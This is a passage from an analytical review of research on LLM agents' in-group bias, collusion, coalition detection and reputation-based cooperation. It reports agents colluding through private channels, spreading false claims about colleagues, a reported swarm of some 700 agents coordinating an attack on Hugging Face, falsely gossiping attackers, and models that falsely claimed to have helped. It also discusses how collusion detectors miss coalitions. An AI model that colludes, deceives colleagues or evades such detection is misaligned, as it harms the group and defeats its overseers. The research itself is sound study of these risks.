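Without labels, the models accepted 13.3% of the wrong answers. Averaged over the three kinds of label, a shared label raised this rate by 3.5 percentage points and a different label lowered it by 5.6, so distrust of outsiders was the larger effect. Participants labeled as human were an exception. The models accepted 11.8% of their wrong answers, which is not a statistically significant difference from 13.3%. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to defer to people may offset the distrust, or that the models assumed unlabeled participants were human.

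Distrust of outsiders helped here because the majority was always wrong. If a model discounts outsiders just as much when they are right, a mixed team will lose good answers. A variation with one dissenter who gave the correct answer suggests that this could happen. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter from the other, the model accepted the wrong answer in 21.4% of cases, compared with 16.7% without a dissenter. The dissenter's answer may have increased errors by drawing attention to the difference between the groups.

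Asking the models to reason before answering lowered the no-label rate to 6.7%, and the average effects of labels were no longer significant. But reasoning does not always remove favoritism. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, had a label effect of 8.18 in Chen's costless task, and the agents in Exclusion generated reasoning too. Reasoning may have helped in Soffer and colleagues' study because the questions have correct answers that a model can work out, whereas reasoning cannot show which of two strangers deserves more points.

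In all three experiments, an arbitrary color could change how an agent treated others. The size of the effect varied, and it was largest when the agent had little other information and lost nothing by taking sides.

### Tribes without allegiance

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, also report "tribalism", but in a different sense. In 43 runs, three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request a unit from a supply of one or two. Requesting was the winning choice if the supply covered all requests; otherwise, staying out was. The agents could not communicate and did not know that the others were LLMs.

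An algorithm sorted the 154 agents from all the runs by their behavior, and Mori and Johnson called 27.3% of them aggressive, 24.7% conservative and 48.1% opportunistic. These "tribes" are types of behavior rather than coalitions, since two agents in the same tribe may never have been in the same run. Some of these types may come from the prompts, several of which gave agents a personality, such as cautious or optimistic.

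The study is more informative about competition between agents that think alike. Requests exceeded the supply in 72.5% of rounds with larger models and 53.8% with smaller ones. Mori and Johnson compare these rates with those of agents that request at random, each with a probability equal to the supply divided by the number of agents. Random requests would exceed the supply in 26% of rounds with three agents and one unit, and in 31% with four agents and two units.

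But the prompt told agents to maximize their own payoff, which leads to more overloads. Suppose three agents compete for one unit and each requests it with probability p. An agent that requests it wins if both others stay out, which has probability (1 − p)², and an agent that stays out wins if both others request it, which has probability p². These probabilities are equal at p = ½, where no agent can gain by changing its behavior and the supply is overloaded in half of all rounds. The same reasoning gives 57% for four agents and two units. The smaller models' rate of 53.8% is about what independent, self-interested agents would produce, so only the larger models' rate needs another explanation. The larger models may reason alike from the same history and make requests at the same time, but Mori and Johnson warn that other settings also differed between the runs.

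### Measuring collusion

To identify collusion, an auditor needs an exact statement of the group's objective. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that have one, such as assigning software tickets, scheduling meetings and moving patients and supplies between hospitals. The group's reward is the sum of the rewards credited to its members, so the auditor can compare any outcome with the best possible one.

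Overall regret is the highest reward the group could have earned minus the reward it did earn. An agent's own regret is the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it did earn. The measure of what a coalition gained is then

coalition advantage = average regret of non-members − average regret of members.

For example, four agents each choose one of six tickets, worth 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 2 points. If two agents choose the same ticket, the second earns nothing. The best possible total is 28. Agents A and B agree to take the tickets worth 10 and 8, and persuade C and D that other agents are taking the tickets worth 6 and 4. C and D take the two tickets worth 2, and the group earns 22, so the overall regret is 6. C could have earned 4 more points by switching to the ticket worth 6, and so could D. A and B could not have done better, so the coalition advantage is 4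 − 0 = 4.

Now suppose that C is an expert who would earn 12 from the first ticket. A takes it anyway, B takes the second, and C and D take those worth 6 and 4. The group earns 28 instead of a possible 30, but no agent could have done better by changing only its own choice, so the coalition advantage is zero. This measure detects coalitions that steer others toward poor choices. It misses those that take what another agent could have used better, although overall regret includes that loss.

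Both numbers could result from C and D choosing badly without intending to collude, so Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read the agents' messages and rate the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

The main experiment gave two agents in each team a private channel, and either left the agents' instructions unchanged or told the pair to maximize their joint reward. With unchanged instructions, coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, and the rating of the messages rose by at least one point in 2. When the pair was told to maximize their joint reward, coalition advantage rose in 15 models, and the rating rose by at least one point in 15.

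Nakamura and colleagues write in their abstract that most models "exhibit a propensity to collude" when they have a private channel. The evidence for collusive actions is weaker. Advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but if the channel made no difference, it would still rise in at least that many about a third of the time. The average increase across all the models was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. An appendix accordingly describes the effect as mainly one of communication. GPT-4.1 mini did show a significant increase in advantage in a test expanded from 10 to 50 paired comparisons, but the researchers had selected it for the larger test because its first result was high.

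The message ratings did rise reliably, by 0.51 points on average. But in a sample message from a pair with unchanged instructions, an agent claims a poster task and suggests that its partner avoid duplicating the work, as a good colleague might. On one of the three scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of a second channel. Giving the whole team an extra open channel would test whether secrecy matters.

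Talk and action diverged most clearly in "collusion on paper". Pairs of Kimi K2 agents in teams of six were told to collude and planned to do so, but gained no significant advantage. They did no better when they chose first, although better options were available. Someone reading only the messages would have overestimated the harm the pairs did. A coalition can also gain an advantage while its messages look innocent. Across models, the change in advantage was not significantly correlated with the change in the rating (correlations of −0.24 and −0.14).

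Access to shared resources can matter more than a willingness to collude. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent distributing supplies usually achieved their aims, whether they tried to benefit themselves or to damage the group. Coalitions of only departments had fewer useful actions and often failed. In the meeting task, as more agents repeated a false claim about a colleague's availability, more of the others believed it, but the group's schedule did not get proportionally worse.

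A large case of unplanned coordination occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. According to a summary by Del Giudice and colleagues, about 700 of some 1,200 independently launched agents organized themselves on a shared message board, with roles and task assignments that nobody had designed. Soffer and colleagues add that the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and pressed one another to follow emerging norms. These accounts do not establish whether this shared identity drew agents in or grew out of their cooperation.

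### Inferring agreements from messages

Colosseum's measures require the auditor to know who belongs to the coalition. In a real group, the auditor would first have to find this out, for example by reading the agents' negotiations. Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, tried this on Diplomacy games between people. They defined an agreement as a pair of orders, one for a unit belonging to each player. A player could have agreements with several others at once, so the coalitions can overlap.

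Their method first has GPT-4o list the places on the map that two players discussed. A second model, which Meta had trained to predict moves for its Diplomacy agent Cicero, predicts each unit's move once before the conversation and again after it. An agreement is more likely if the players discussed a relevant place and the conversation changed the prediction. A simple classifier then decides whether the players reached an agreement.

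| Method | Detections that were real agreements (%) | Real agreements detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 26 | 47 |
| Predicted moves alone | 43 | 45 |
| Combined method | 63 | 48 |

Even the combined method missed about half of the agreements, and 37% of its detections were false. A detector that rarely raises a false alarm can still have a high share of false detections when agreements are rare. Kulkarni and colleagues found agreements in 2.6% of the cases they labeled by hand. Among 1,000 such cases, the method would find about 12 of the 26 agreements and raise about 7 false alarms, which is less than 1% of the 974 cases without an agreement.

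A second step estimates whether players will keep an agreement. It multiplies the agreement's value to each player by how likely that player thinks the partner is to honor it. Among agreements that the first step detected, this score ranked 74% of the honored ones above every alternative, compared with 26% of the broken ones. Errors in the first step affect these figures. If it detects an agreement that two players never made, and the player would have made the move anyway, the data count that agreement as honored.

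The method would need retraining for other settings because its move-prediction model was trained on human games of Diplomacy. It also cannot detect a coalition that coordinates without discussing its plans.

### Comparing internal states

An auditor who runs the models can also look inside them. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, used the agents' hidden states, the numbers that a neural network computes while processing its input. For each pair of agents they estimated the mutual information

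I(Hᵢ; Hⱼ) = H(Hᵢ) + H(Hⱼ) − H(Hᵢ, Hⱼ),

where H(Hᵢ) is the uncertainty about agent i's hidden state and H(Hᵢ, Hⱼ) the uncertainty about the two states together. It is zero if one agent's state reveals nothing about the other's. Mutual information then serves as the strength of the tie between two agents, and the method looks for a division of the group that cuts as little of it as possible. For a division into A and B, it seeks a low value of

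cut(A, B)/vol(A) + cut(A, B)/vol(B).

Here cut(A, B) is the total strength of the ties between the two sides, and vol(A) is the sum, over all agents in A, of the strengths of their ties. Dividing by this volume makes the method less likely to split off just one weakly connected agent.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 share a tie of 0.9, agents 3 and 4 do too, and every other tie is 0.1. Separating the two pairs cuts four ties of 0.1, or 0.4 in total. Each agent's ties add up to 1.1, so each side has a volume of 2.2 and the result is 0.4/2.2 + 0.4/2.2 = 0.36. Splitting off agent 1 alone gives 1.1/1.1 + 1.1/3.3 = 1.33. Lower is better, so the method separates the pairs. Berg and colleagues use a standard approximation from linear algebra instead of checking every division. Because the method always returns some division, they also compare the average tie within the two sides with the average tie between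 them. A ratio close to 1 means the division is probably meaningless.

They first tested the method on twelve small neural networks, which were not LLMs. The networks received rewards for coordinating in three groups of four, each containing two pairs. The method's first division kept all three groups intact in four of five runs, and further divisions found all six pairs every time. When two networks swapped groups during training, the method found the new arrangement in every run.

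In a control, Berg and colleagues trained twelve networks separately, each to follow one of three fixed rules. Networks with the same rule chose the same action 98.4% of the time, even though they had never interacted. Two methods based on behavior wrongly identified three coalitions. The hidden-state method gave a ratio of 1.01 and correctly found no meaningful division.

The hidden states showed no false groups only because each network received different inputs during the measurement. When all the networks received the same inputs, the false groups appeared there too. The successful tests may have the same problem, because networks in the same group received a common target as part of their input. This could have made their hidden states correlate even without any learned coordination. Repeating the measurement on untrained networks would show how much of the result comes from the shared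 input. Shared input would also be a serious problem when measuring LLM agents that read the same message board.

The LLM test used a single small model, Qwen3-0.6B, rather than separate agents. The model read short descriptions of Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and Berg and colleagues compared its hidden states at the four names. When the text described two teams, the method recovered them in all five sets of prompts. When the text described one united team, the method returned the same division into pairs in one set out of five, about what the researchers expected by chance.

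When the team labels contradicted the described interactions, the division followed the labels in all five sets. It followed the interactions only when the text contained no labels. Such a detector might therefore find the factions in a labeled group but miss collusion between two agents with different labels.

Neither detection method has been tested on separate LLM agents that are known to be colluding. Nakamura and colleagues' teams would allow this test, because the experimenter knows which two agents were told to collude. A team of six has 15 possible pairs, so a random guess would be right about 7% of the time. Teams in which two agents have a private channel but no instruction to collude would show how often a detector mistakes ordinary cooperation for collusion.

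## What a reputation is and when it supports cooperation

Agents that cannot detect a coalition may still learn which colleagues to avoid from those colleagues' past behavior. The word "reputation" can refer to several parts of this process. If B breaks a promise to A, A has a private memory of it. If a platform shows everyone that B keeps 80% of its promises, B has a public score. If C has never met B but hears about the broken promise from A, C has learned of it through gossip. B may have had a good reason for breaking the promise, so C still needs a norm, meaning a shared rule for judging acts as good or bad, to decide whether B did wrong.

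Private memory is enough for direct reciprocity, in which A refuses to help B because B let A down. But an agent in a group of 100 may never meet the same partner twice. Indirect reciprocity relies instead on what *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* calls a group's collective memories.

### The donation game

Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity with the donation game. In each round, the program pairs agents at random and makes one the donor and the other the recipient. The donor can give up an amount c to give the recipient a larger amount b. If the two never meet again, the donor gains by refusing, although everyone would do better if everyone helped.

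Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, analyzed a simple version in which an agent's record shows only whether it helped the last time it was a donor. Discriminators refuse to help recipients who they know refused last time, and help everyone else, including strangers.

Suppose that everyone else is a discriminator, that helping costs 1 and gives 4, and that a donor knows its partner's record with probability q = 0.5. An agent that refuses saves 1. Between one turn as donor and the next, it will be a recipient once on average, and will then lose a benefit of 4 with probability 0.5. The refusal saves 1 and costs 2, so the agent should help. With q = 0.2, the expected loss would be only 0.8, and the agent should refuse. Helping pays if qb > c, or

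q > c/b.

The game must also last long enough for a refusal to have consequences. Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), which is 3 in this example. If agents know which round is the last, they have no reason to help in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the start. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that self-interested agents would then never help, even with complete public records. Telling LLM agents how many rounds they will play therefore removes the rational motive for building a reputation.

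Even when q exceeds c/b, cooperation may never start. If a fraction x of the agents are discriminators and the rest always refuse, discriminators do better than the rest in a long game only if x > c/(qb). In the example, at least half of the agents must already be discriminators.

Larger groups make it harder to know a partner's record. Nowak and Sigmund simulated groups in which about ten agents observed each act. Strategies with higher payoffs became more common in the next generation. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. The number of interactions per agent was the same, but a smaller share of the agents saw each one in a larger group. A public score avoids this problem if every agent reads it.

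### Judging the act alone

These models use image scoring, which judges donors only by whether they help. Refusing to help a known defector therefore damages an agent's record as much as refusing to help an honest partner.

This gives agents a reason not to punish anyone. If a good record is worth more than what a donor gives up by helping, then helping a defector is worthwhile too, because it improves the donor's record just as much. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) describes agents that help everyone as second-order free riders, because they leave the punishing to others. While nobody defects, they earn as much as discriminators, so they can become more common by chance until there are enough of them for defectors to exploit. Nowak and Sigmund's simulations went through endless cycles of this kind. Errors make the problem worse because there is always someone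 to punish, and punishing always leaves the punisher worse off. *A tale of two defectors* concludes that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once errors occur.

People seem to expect others to judge them this way. In experiments reviewed in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005), players who had justifiably refused to help a defector tended to give more in the next round, as if to make up for it.

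### Considering the recipient's reputation

A second-order norm also takes account of the recipient's reputation. Under the common ones, helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad, but they differ over bad recipients. Under simple standing, either helping or refusing a bad recipient is good. Under stern judging, refusing a bad recipient is good and helping one is bad. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) found that this norm emerged in an evolutionary model.

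Suppose that four agents begin with good reputations and then act as follows:

| Act | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| B refuses A | B becomes bad | B becomes bad | B becomes bad |
| C refuses B | C becomes bad | C stays good | C stays good |
| D helps B | D stays good | D stays good | D becomes bad |
| B helps A | B becomes good | B becomes good | B becomes good |

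At the end, C has a bad reputation under image scoring because it punished a defector, while D has one under stern judging because it helped a defector. Under simple standing, everyone has a good reputation. Bad reputations can also spread under image scoring, because any agent that refuses to help C over its record gets a bad reputation too. The spread stops when a donor does not know its partner's record or helps regardless.

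Under third-order norms, a donor's new reputation also depends on its previous one. There are 256 such norms and 16 rules a donor can use to decide whether to help, which makes 4,096 combinations. According to Nowak and Sigmund's 2005 review, the biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found that only eight of these combinations both sustain cooperation and resist invasion by other strategies. All of these "leading eight" allow a good donor to refuse to help a bad recipient without losing its good reputation.

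These norms require more information than image scoring does. To judge C's refusal to help B, an observer must know B's reputation at the time, which depended on how B had treated A and on A's reputation then. The observer can look this up if the agents share a current list of who is good and bad, but with only a log of who helped whom, it would have to work through the whole history.

### Groups with mixed reputations

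Unlike a donor deciding whether to help one recipient, an agent in a public goods game cannot withhold help from colleagues with bad reputations without also hurting those with good ones. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked which norms sustain cooperation in this case.

Wei and colleagues' main model is a public goods game in which each of three agents can contribute 1 unit, and contributions are multiplied by R. A norm assigns a good or bad reputation for each act, depending on the agent's own reputation and on how many of the other two agents have good reputations. They checked all 262,144 pairings of the 4,096 possible norms with the 64 possible strategies. A pair counted as stable if any rare agent with a different strategy would earn less than the rest. They excluded strategies of never contributing, which are stable under every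 norm.

With error rates of 2%, Wei and colleagues found 656 stable cooperative pairs at R = 2, 250 at R = 1.5 and 128 at R = 1.1. These 128 pairs also kept more than 90% of the payoff from full cooperation, and they share a rule that the paper summarizes as "all good, help; one bad, halt". If both colleagues are good, an agent earns a good reputation by contributing and a bad one by withholding. If exactly one colleague is bad, a good agent should withhold, and it keeps its good reputation by doing so. The norms may differ on everything else, including what to do when both colleagues are bad, because such cases are rare in a cooperative population.

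The rule stops defectors from profiting from groups that still contain an honest contributor. At R = 2, an agent that withholds while both colleagues contribute earns four times as much as each of them. Once it has a bad reputation, good colleagues withhold too, so it earns nothing from them, but they also earn nothing from one another.

This problem could be severe in larger groups. If 5% of agents have a bad reputation, the other members of an agent's group all have good reputations in 90% of groups of three, 63% of groups of ten and 29% of groups of 25. Wei and colleagues found the same rule in groups of four, but did not report a full search for larger groups. Their model also assumes an infinitely large population, randomly chosen groups, and complete agreement on the norm and on everyone's reputation.

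The abstract calls the rule "both necessary and sufficient" for cooperation, which is too strong. At R = 2, another 528 pairs are stable without it, though with less cooperation. The rule is necessary only for keeping cooperation high despite errors and stable even when contributing brings little gain. And it is not always sufficient, because the outcome can depend on how many agents start with good reputations. If h is the share of good agents, it changes according to

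dh/dt = h · T_G + (1 − h) · T_B − h,

where T_G is the probability that a good agent is still good after its next game, and T_B is the probability that a bad agent becomes good. Both depend on h, because an agent's chance of redeeming itself depends on whom it meets.

Under one harsh norm, a bad agent can regain a good reputation only by contributing alongside two good colleagues, and a good agent that meets two bad ones becomes bad whatever it does. If agents fail to make 2% of their intended contributions, and observers wrongly condemn 5% of good acts but wrongly approve only 0.01% of bad ones, the equation has a tipping point at about 58% good agents. The share of good agents settles at 91% if it starts above that point and falls almost to zero if it starts below. If good agents can instead withhold their contributions when grouped with two bad colleagues without losing their reputation,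 the tipping point drops to about 6%.

Wei and colleagues found tipping points in only 12 of the 128 pairs, all of which make it hard for agents with a bad reputation to regain a good one. In the example they examined most closely, a tipping point appeared only when wrongful condemnations were more than about 20 times as common as wrongful approvals. An occasional undeserved good reputation can help a group recover, although it also helps defectors.

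### LLMs as judges of conduct

Wei and colleagues also tested whether LLMs judge by this rule. They asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether a single act in a three-player game was acceptable. The 12 cases covered every combination of the agent's reputation, the number of good colleagues and the act. Each model judged every case 50 times under each of three prompts, giving 3,600 verdicts. The acts had the neutral labels X and Y, and a second version used "cooperate" and "defect".

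When given a basic description of the game, both models almost always approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, much as image scoring does. Another prompt summarized what the leading eight have in common, and a third explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and that withholding could be a legitimate punishment. These two prompts made the models more willing to approve of withholding, especially when both colleagues were bad. They approved of a good agent withholding from a bad one in only a minority of runs. Results were similar with the labels "cooperate" and "defect".

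Wei and colleagues conclude that LLMs are too forgiving to judge reputations reliably, but their test may exaggerate how forgiving the models are. Although the labels were neutral, the prompt described contributing as voluntarily taking on a personal burden for the group, which makes it sound virtuous. The summary of the leading eight covered only pairs, so the models had to guess how to extend it to groups with both good and bad players. Wei and colleagues call punishing only when all the other players are bad an "intuitive extension", and the models came close to doing this. Withholding a contribution in a mixed group also hurts the good player, which is a reasonable ground for disapproval.

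The models also judged isolated acts and never played the game, so the test does not show that a group relying on their verdicts would collapse. Wei and colleagues could estimate whether it would by replacing the fixed norm in their equations with each model's measured approval rates. They also cite earlier work in which strict agents sustained cooperation in three-player games under image scoring alone.

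### How a reputation can mislead

Even under a good norm, observers misjudge each other when they disagree about the facts. Suppose C saw B refuse to help A, but D did not. C then refuses to help B, so D, who still thinks B is good, considers C bad. If D then refuses to help C, C's friends will condemn D. *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* warns that such disagreements can lead to a cascade of bad reputations and eventually to general defection.

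Under stern judging, disagreement could also split a group into factions. If helping and a good reputation count as +1, and refusing and a bad reputation as −1, an observer's verdict on the donor is the act multiplied by the recipient's reputation. This resembles Heider's balance rule, which two hostile camps can satisfy indefinitely. Members who help their own camp and refuse to help the other look good to their own side and bad to the other, so their acts confirm the opinions both sides already hold.

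Gossip can bring observers into agreement without making them right. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) discusses a model in which agents repeatedly adopt the opinion of a randomly chosen peer. This increases agreement but does not change the average reputation. If 70 of 100 agents think B is good and they keep copying one another, there is a 70% chance that they will all end up thinking B is good and a 30% chance that they will all end up thinking B is bad, whatever B did. *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* (Giardini and Vilone, 2016) found that cooperation needed a lot of gossip, and that dividing agents into groups could limit the harm from errors in passing it on.

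False reports weaken the incentive to help even if most reports are true. Suppose that a donor hears about its partner with probability q and believes what it hears, and that a fraction f of reports state the opposite of what happened. Refusing then raises the chance of a bad report from f to 1 − f, so helping pays only if

qb(1 − 2f) > c.

With the earlier values of b = 4, c = 1 and q = 0.5, the incentive disappears when a quarter of reports are false. Omissions can also mislead. In RepuNet, the LLM-agent system in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), an agent rates its satisfaction with an interaction and then decides whether to gossip, so others may hear little about ordinary conduct.

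An agent can also escape a bad record by taking a new name. Nowak and Sigmund's discriminators help strangers, and *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) likewise treats a partner as good if its reputation is unknown. If helping lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and taking a new name lowers it by 0.3, an agent that refuses to help and then changes its name ends up 0.7 better off than if it had helped, however reliable the records are. To deter this, taking a new name has to lower the agent's payoff by more than helping does.

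Treating strangers as bad would remove this advantage, but it would also penalize honest newcomers, and in a group of strangers nobody would help first. Nowak and Sigmund show that discriminators who trust strangers outcompete those who do not, but agents in their model cannot change names. An operator of LLM agents can easily start another copy under a new name, or put a different LLM behind a name that has a good record.

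## Tests of reputation systems on LLM agents

A record of past conduct supports cooperation only if agents consult it and care what their own record will show. Experiments on whether LLM agents do this have had mixed results. In two systems, RepuNet and ALIGN, cooperation rose sharply once agents could judge one another. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with other ways of supporting cooperation and found much smaller gains from reputation. One difference between the experiments is how the record is made. RepuNet's agents keep private opinions of each other, ALIGN's agents post evaluations for everyone to read, and in CoopEval the program lists what each agent did.

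### Private opinions and ties

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* describes what RepuNet's agents do after an encounter. After agent A meets agent B, A updates its self-reputation, a short description of how it thinks others see it, taking into account the encounter and the character assigned in its prompt. It also writes or revises its opinion of B, called a peer reputation, and gives B a score. A is prompted to consider B's trustworthiness, inclination to help and cooperate, and competence. A then decides whether to form a tie with B or keep an existing one. A tie means that A is willing to interact with B in future.

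A also decides whether to gossip about B. If so, it picks a listener, C, from its network. C summarizes the message and rates its credibility on a five-point scale, considering A's reputation and how much of the earlier gossip C found unbelievable. C then updates its own opinion of B and may cut its tie with B. C cannot form a tie with an agent it has never met. The LLM makes all these judgments in response to prompts, and no formula converts conduct into a score.

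The main experiments used 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, which started with no ties to each other and met in pairs. The prompts described ten of them as self-interested and ten as altruistic. One scenario was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators earned 3 each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned 5 while the cooperator earned nothing. In another, agents discussed a voluntary program to reduce electricity use, and every five rounds they could change their decision about joining. In the third, a trustee proposed how to divide the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepted, the money doubled, and the trustee then honored or broke the agreement.

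The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs:

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Electricity program | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| Reputations without gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Gossip without reputations | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

The gains were similar with other LLMs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, RepuNet raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

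Zhu and colleagues, who built ALIGN, point out that RepuNet's groups included altruistic agents from the start. The groups without RepuNet included them too, so the altruists alone cannot explain the higher cooperation with RepuNet. If all 20 agents played equally often, the 9% cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma without RepuNet means that the altruists cooperated at most 18% of the time. With RepuNet, the rate was 93%, so the self-interested agents must have cooperated at least 86% of the time. The altruists may still have been needed to start cooperation, which a test with 20 self-interested agents could show.

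In RepuNet, gossip added only 2 to 4 percentage points when agents already kept opinions of one another, which is about the size of the reported margins of error. Without gossip, an agent can form an opinion of another only from their own encounters. Most of RepuNet's success therefore does not require indirect reciprocity. Agents who remember how a partner treated them, and who can meet that partner again, may be reciprocating directly. Gossip seems to have helped more when agents had no stored reputations, raising cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 9% to 46%, though that estimate has a margin of error of 21 points.

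Partner choice is another possible cause. As agents revised their ties, agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and agents with bad reputations became isolated. The paper illustrates this with one run per scenario. Without RepuNet, agents formed only a few loose ties in the Prisoner's Dilemma and indiscriminate ties in the electricity scenario, and their early clusters fell apart in the investment scenario. RepuNet lets agents respond to a defector by defecting against it or by avoiding it. None of the four versions kept the opinions while pairing agents at random, so the experiments cannot show how much of the cooperation depended on avoiding defectors.

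The prompts may also have encouraged cooperation directly. RepuNet's prompts require agents to judge others and themselves on their inclination to cooperate, which implies that cooperation is good. The versions without reputations lack both this cue and the judgments. The strong correlation between cooperation and reputation is unsurprising, since agents based reputations partly on cooperation. The character descriptions in the electricity scenario go further by making the self-interested agents reluctant to join initiatives that require sacrifices and one of the altruists eager to explore enrolling in the program.

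About 90% of the gossip in the electricity scenario was positive, and the paper contrasts this with gossip among people. But 85% of the agents ended up taking part, so there was more to praise than to criticize. In one message, an agent praises another for seeing the program as an opportunity for the community, a view that takes no sacrifice to express. If agents can earn a good reputation by expressing such views, that reputation is weak evidence of what they will do when cooperation requires a sacrifice.

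### Gossip on a public log

ALIGN, the Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network, tests indirect reciprocity more directly because no two agents meet twice. Zhu and colleagues used the donation game, with the recipient as the only witness. After the donor acts, the recipient chooses one of five tones, from positive to negative, and writes a message that every agent can read. When an agent later becomes a donor, it reads the public log of messages about its new partner and reviews its own experience. It then considers its long-term interests and decides whether to help.

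In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a recipient chooses the tone "Praising" and thanks the donor for giving 5 units. It reasons that praise will encourage future donors to cooperate with it too.

The agents received instructions to maximize their own long-term payoff, in a game described as having no end. In the version without gossip, they had the same decision process but no messages. These are the percentages of donors who helped:

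| LLM | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 |

Six of the eight LLMs never cooperated without gossip, but all eight cooperated in most cases when agents could gossip. The results for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen are uncertain, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points. Gossip also raised agents' earnings in a second donor-and-recipient game, an investment game and a simulated market.

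These games were shorter than their description suggests. Zhu and colleagues score each agent by subtracting its refusals from its donations, and agents who always helped scored 4, so each agent made only four decisions as a donor. This gave agents little time to learn from experience that a good reputation would benefit them. Those that cooperated almost every time must have expected the benefit from the start. An endless game gives them good reason to expect it, and so does a prompt that explains when cooperation is rational. Some versions of ALIGN's prompt include such an explanation, which, according to Zhu and colleagues, helped some weaker LLMs but was not the main cause of cooperation.

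Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond better to incentives, while chat models cooperate even when it does not serve their interests. In the endless game with gossip, however, the four chat models (the first four in the table) cooperated 87% of the time on average, and the four reasoning models 85%. DeepSeek-V3.1 allows a closer comparison because it ran in both modes, and its rates were 94% and 100%. The difference is clearer in games with a known number of rounds, where self-interested agents have no reason to help. Most reasoning models refused even with gossip, whereas some chat models kept cooperating. Reasoning models also criticized defectors more often, while chat models mostly described a refusal in neutral terms.

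To test whether agents in a fully cooperative group would punish a defector, Zhu and colleagues added one that always refused to help and never gossiped. The others helped it less and less as they encountered it and read about it. This was an easy case, though, because in ALIGN only the agent that was refused help reports the refusal, so the defector's silence protected those who punished it. A defector that gossiped could complain publicly without mentioning that it had refused to help others, and readers would have to work out from earlier messages whether the punishment was justified.

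A harder test included two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else. With most LLMs, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two attackers. This result doesn't show how much damage the attack did, because the ordinary agents could have lost a lot and still earned more than the attackers. Comparing the ordinary agents' earnings with and without the attackers would measure the loss.

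In another version, donors could also report on themselves. Strong reasoning models remained cooperative and mostly honest. Some weaker LLMs refused to help and then claimed to have helped, which lowered their own earnings in the long run.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation fell sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits, as expected, since a reader could not tell praise from blame. When the prompt explained that 1 was positive, several LLMs still cooperated less than with full messages. Zhu and colleagues infer that binary signals cannot replace written gossip. But a simple score may be enough for the LLMs that cooperated as much with the digit as with full messages.

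### A record kept by the program

Tewolde and colleagues gave agents records without opinions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each agent had to maximize its own points, and neutral tags replaced the names of the actions. The agents played four social dilemmas:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating cost an agent 1 unit and gave its partner 2.
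- In the public goods game, three agents played with a multiplier of 1.5.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each chose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differed, the cheaper seller earned 2 more than the lower price and the other seller earned 2 less than it.
- In the trust game, one agent chose whether to invest a further 4 units with another, who simultaneously chose whether to share the returns.

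Under the reputation mechanism, agents changed partners at random every round and saw a record of the previous three rounds. The basic record showed what had happened in the partner's own recent games. An extended record added the histories of the partner's earlier partners, and of their partners in turn. With repeated play, agents kept the same partner. With mediation, agents could let a program choose their actions, and the program followed a published plan that depended on which other agents also used it. With contracts, agents could agree on payments that depended on each agent's actions. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

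Tewolde and colleagues' average payoffs can be converted to a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 100 that everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Reputation, extended record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Reputation, basic record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
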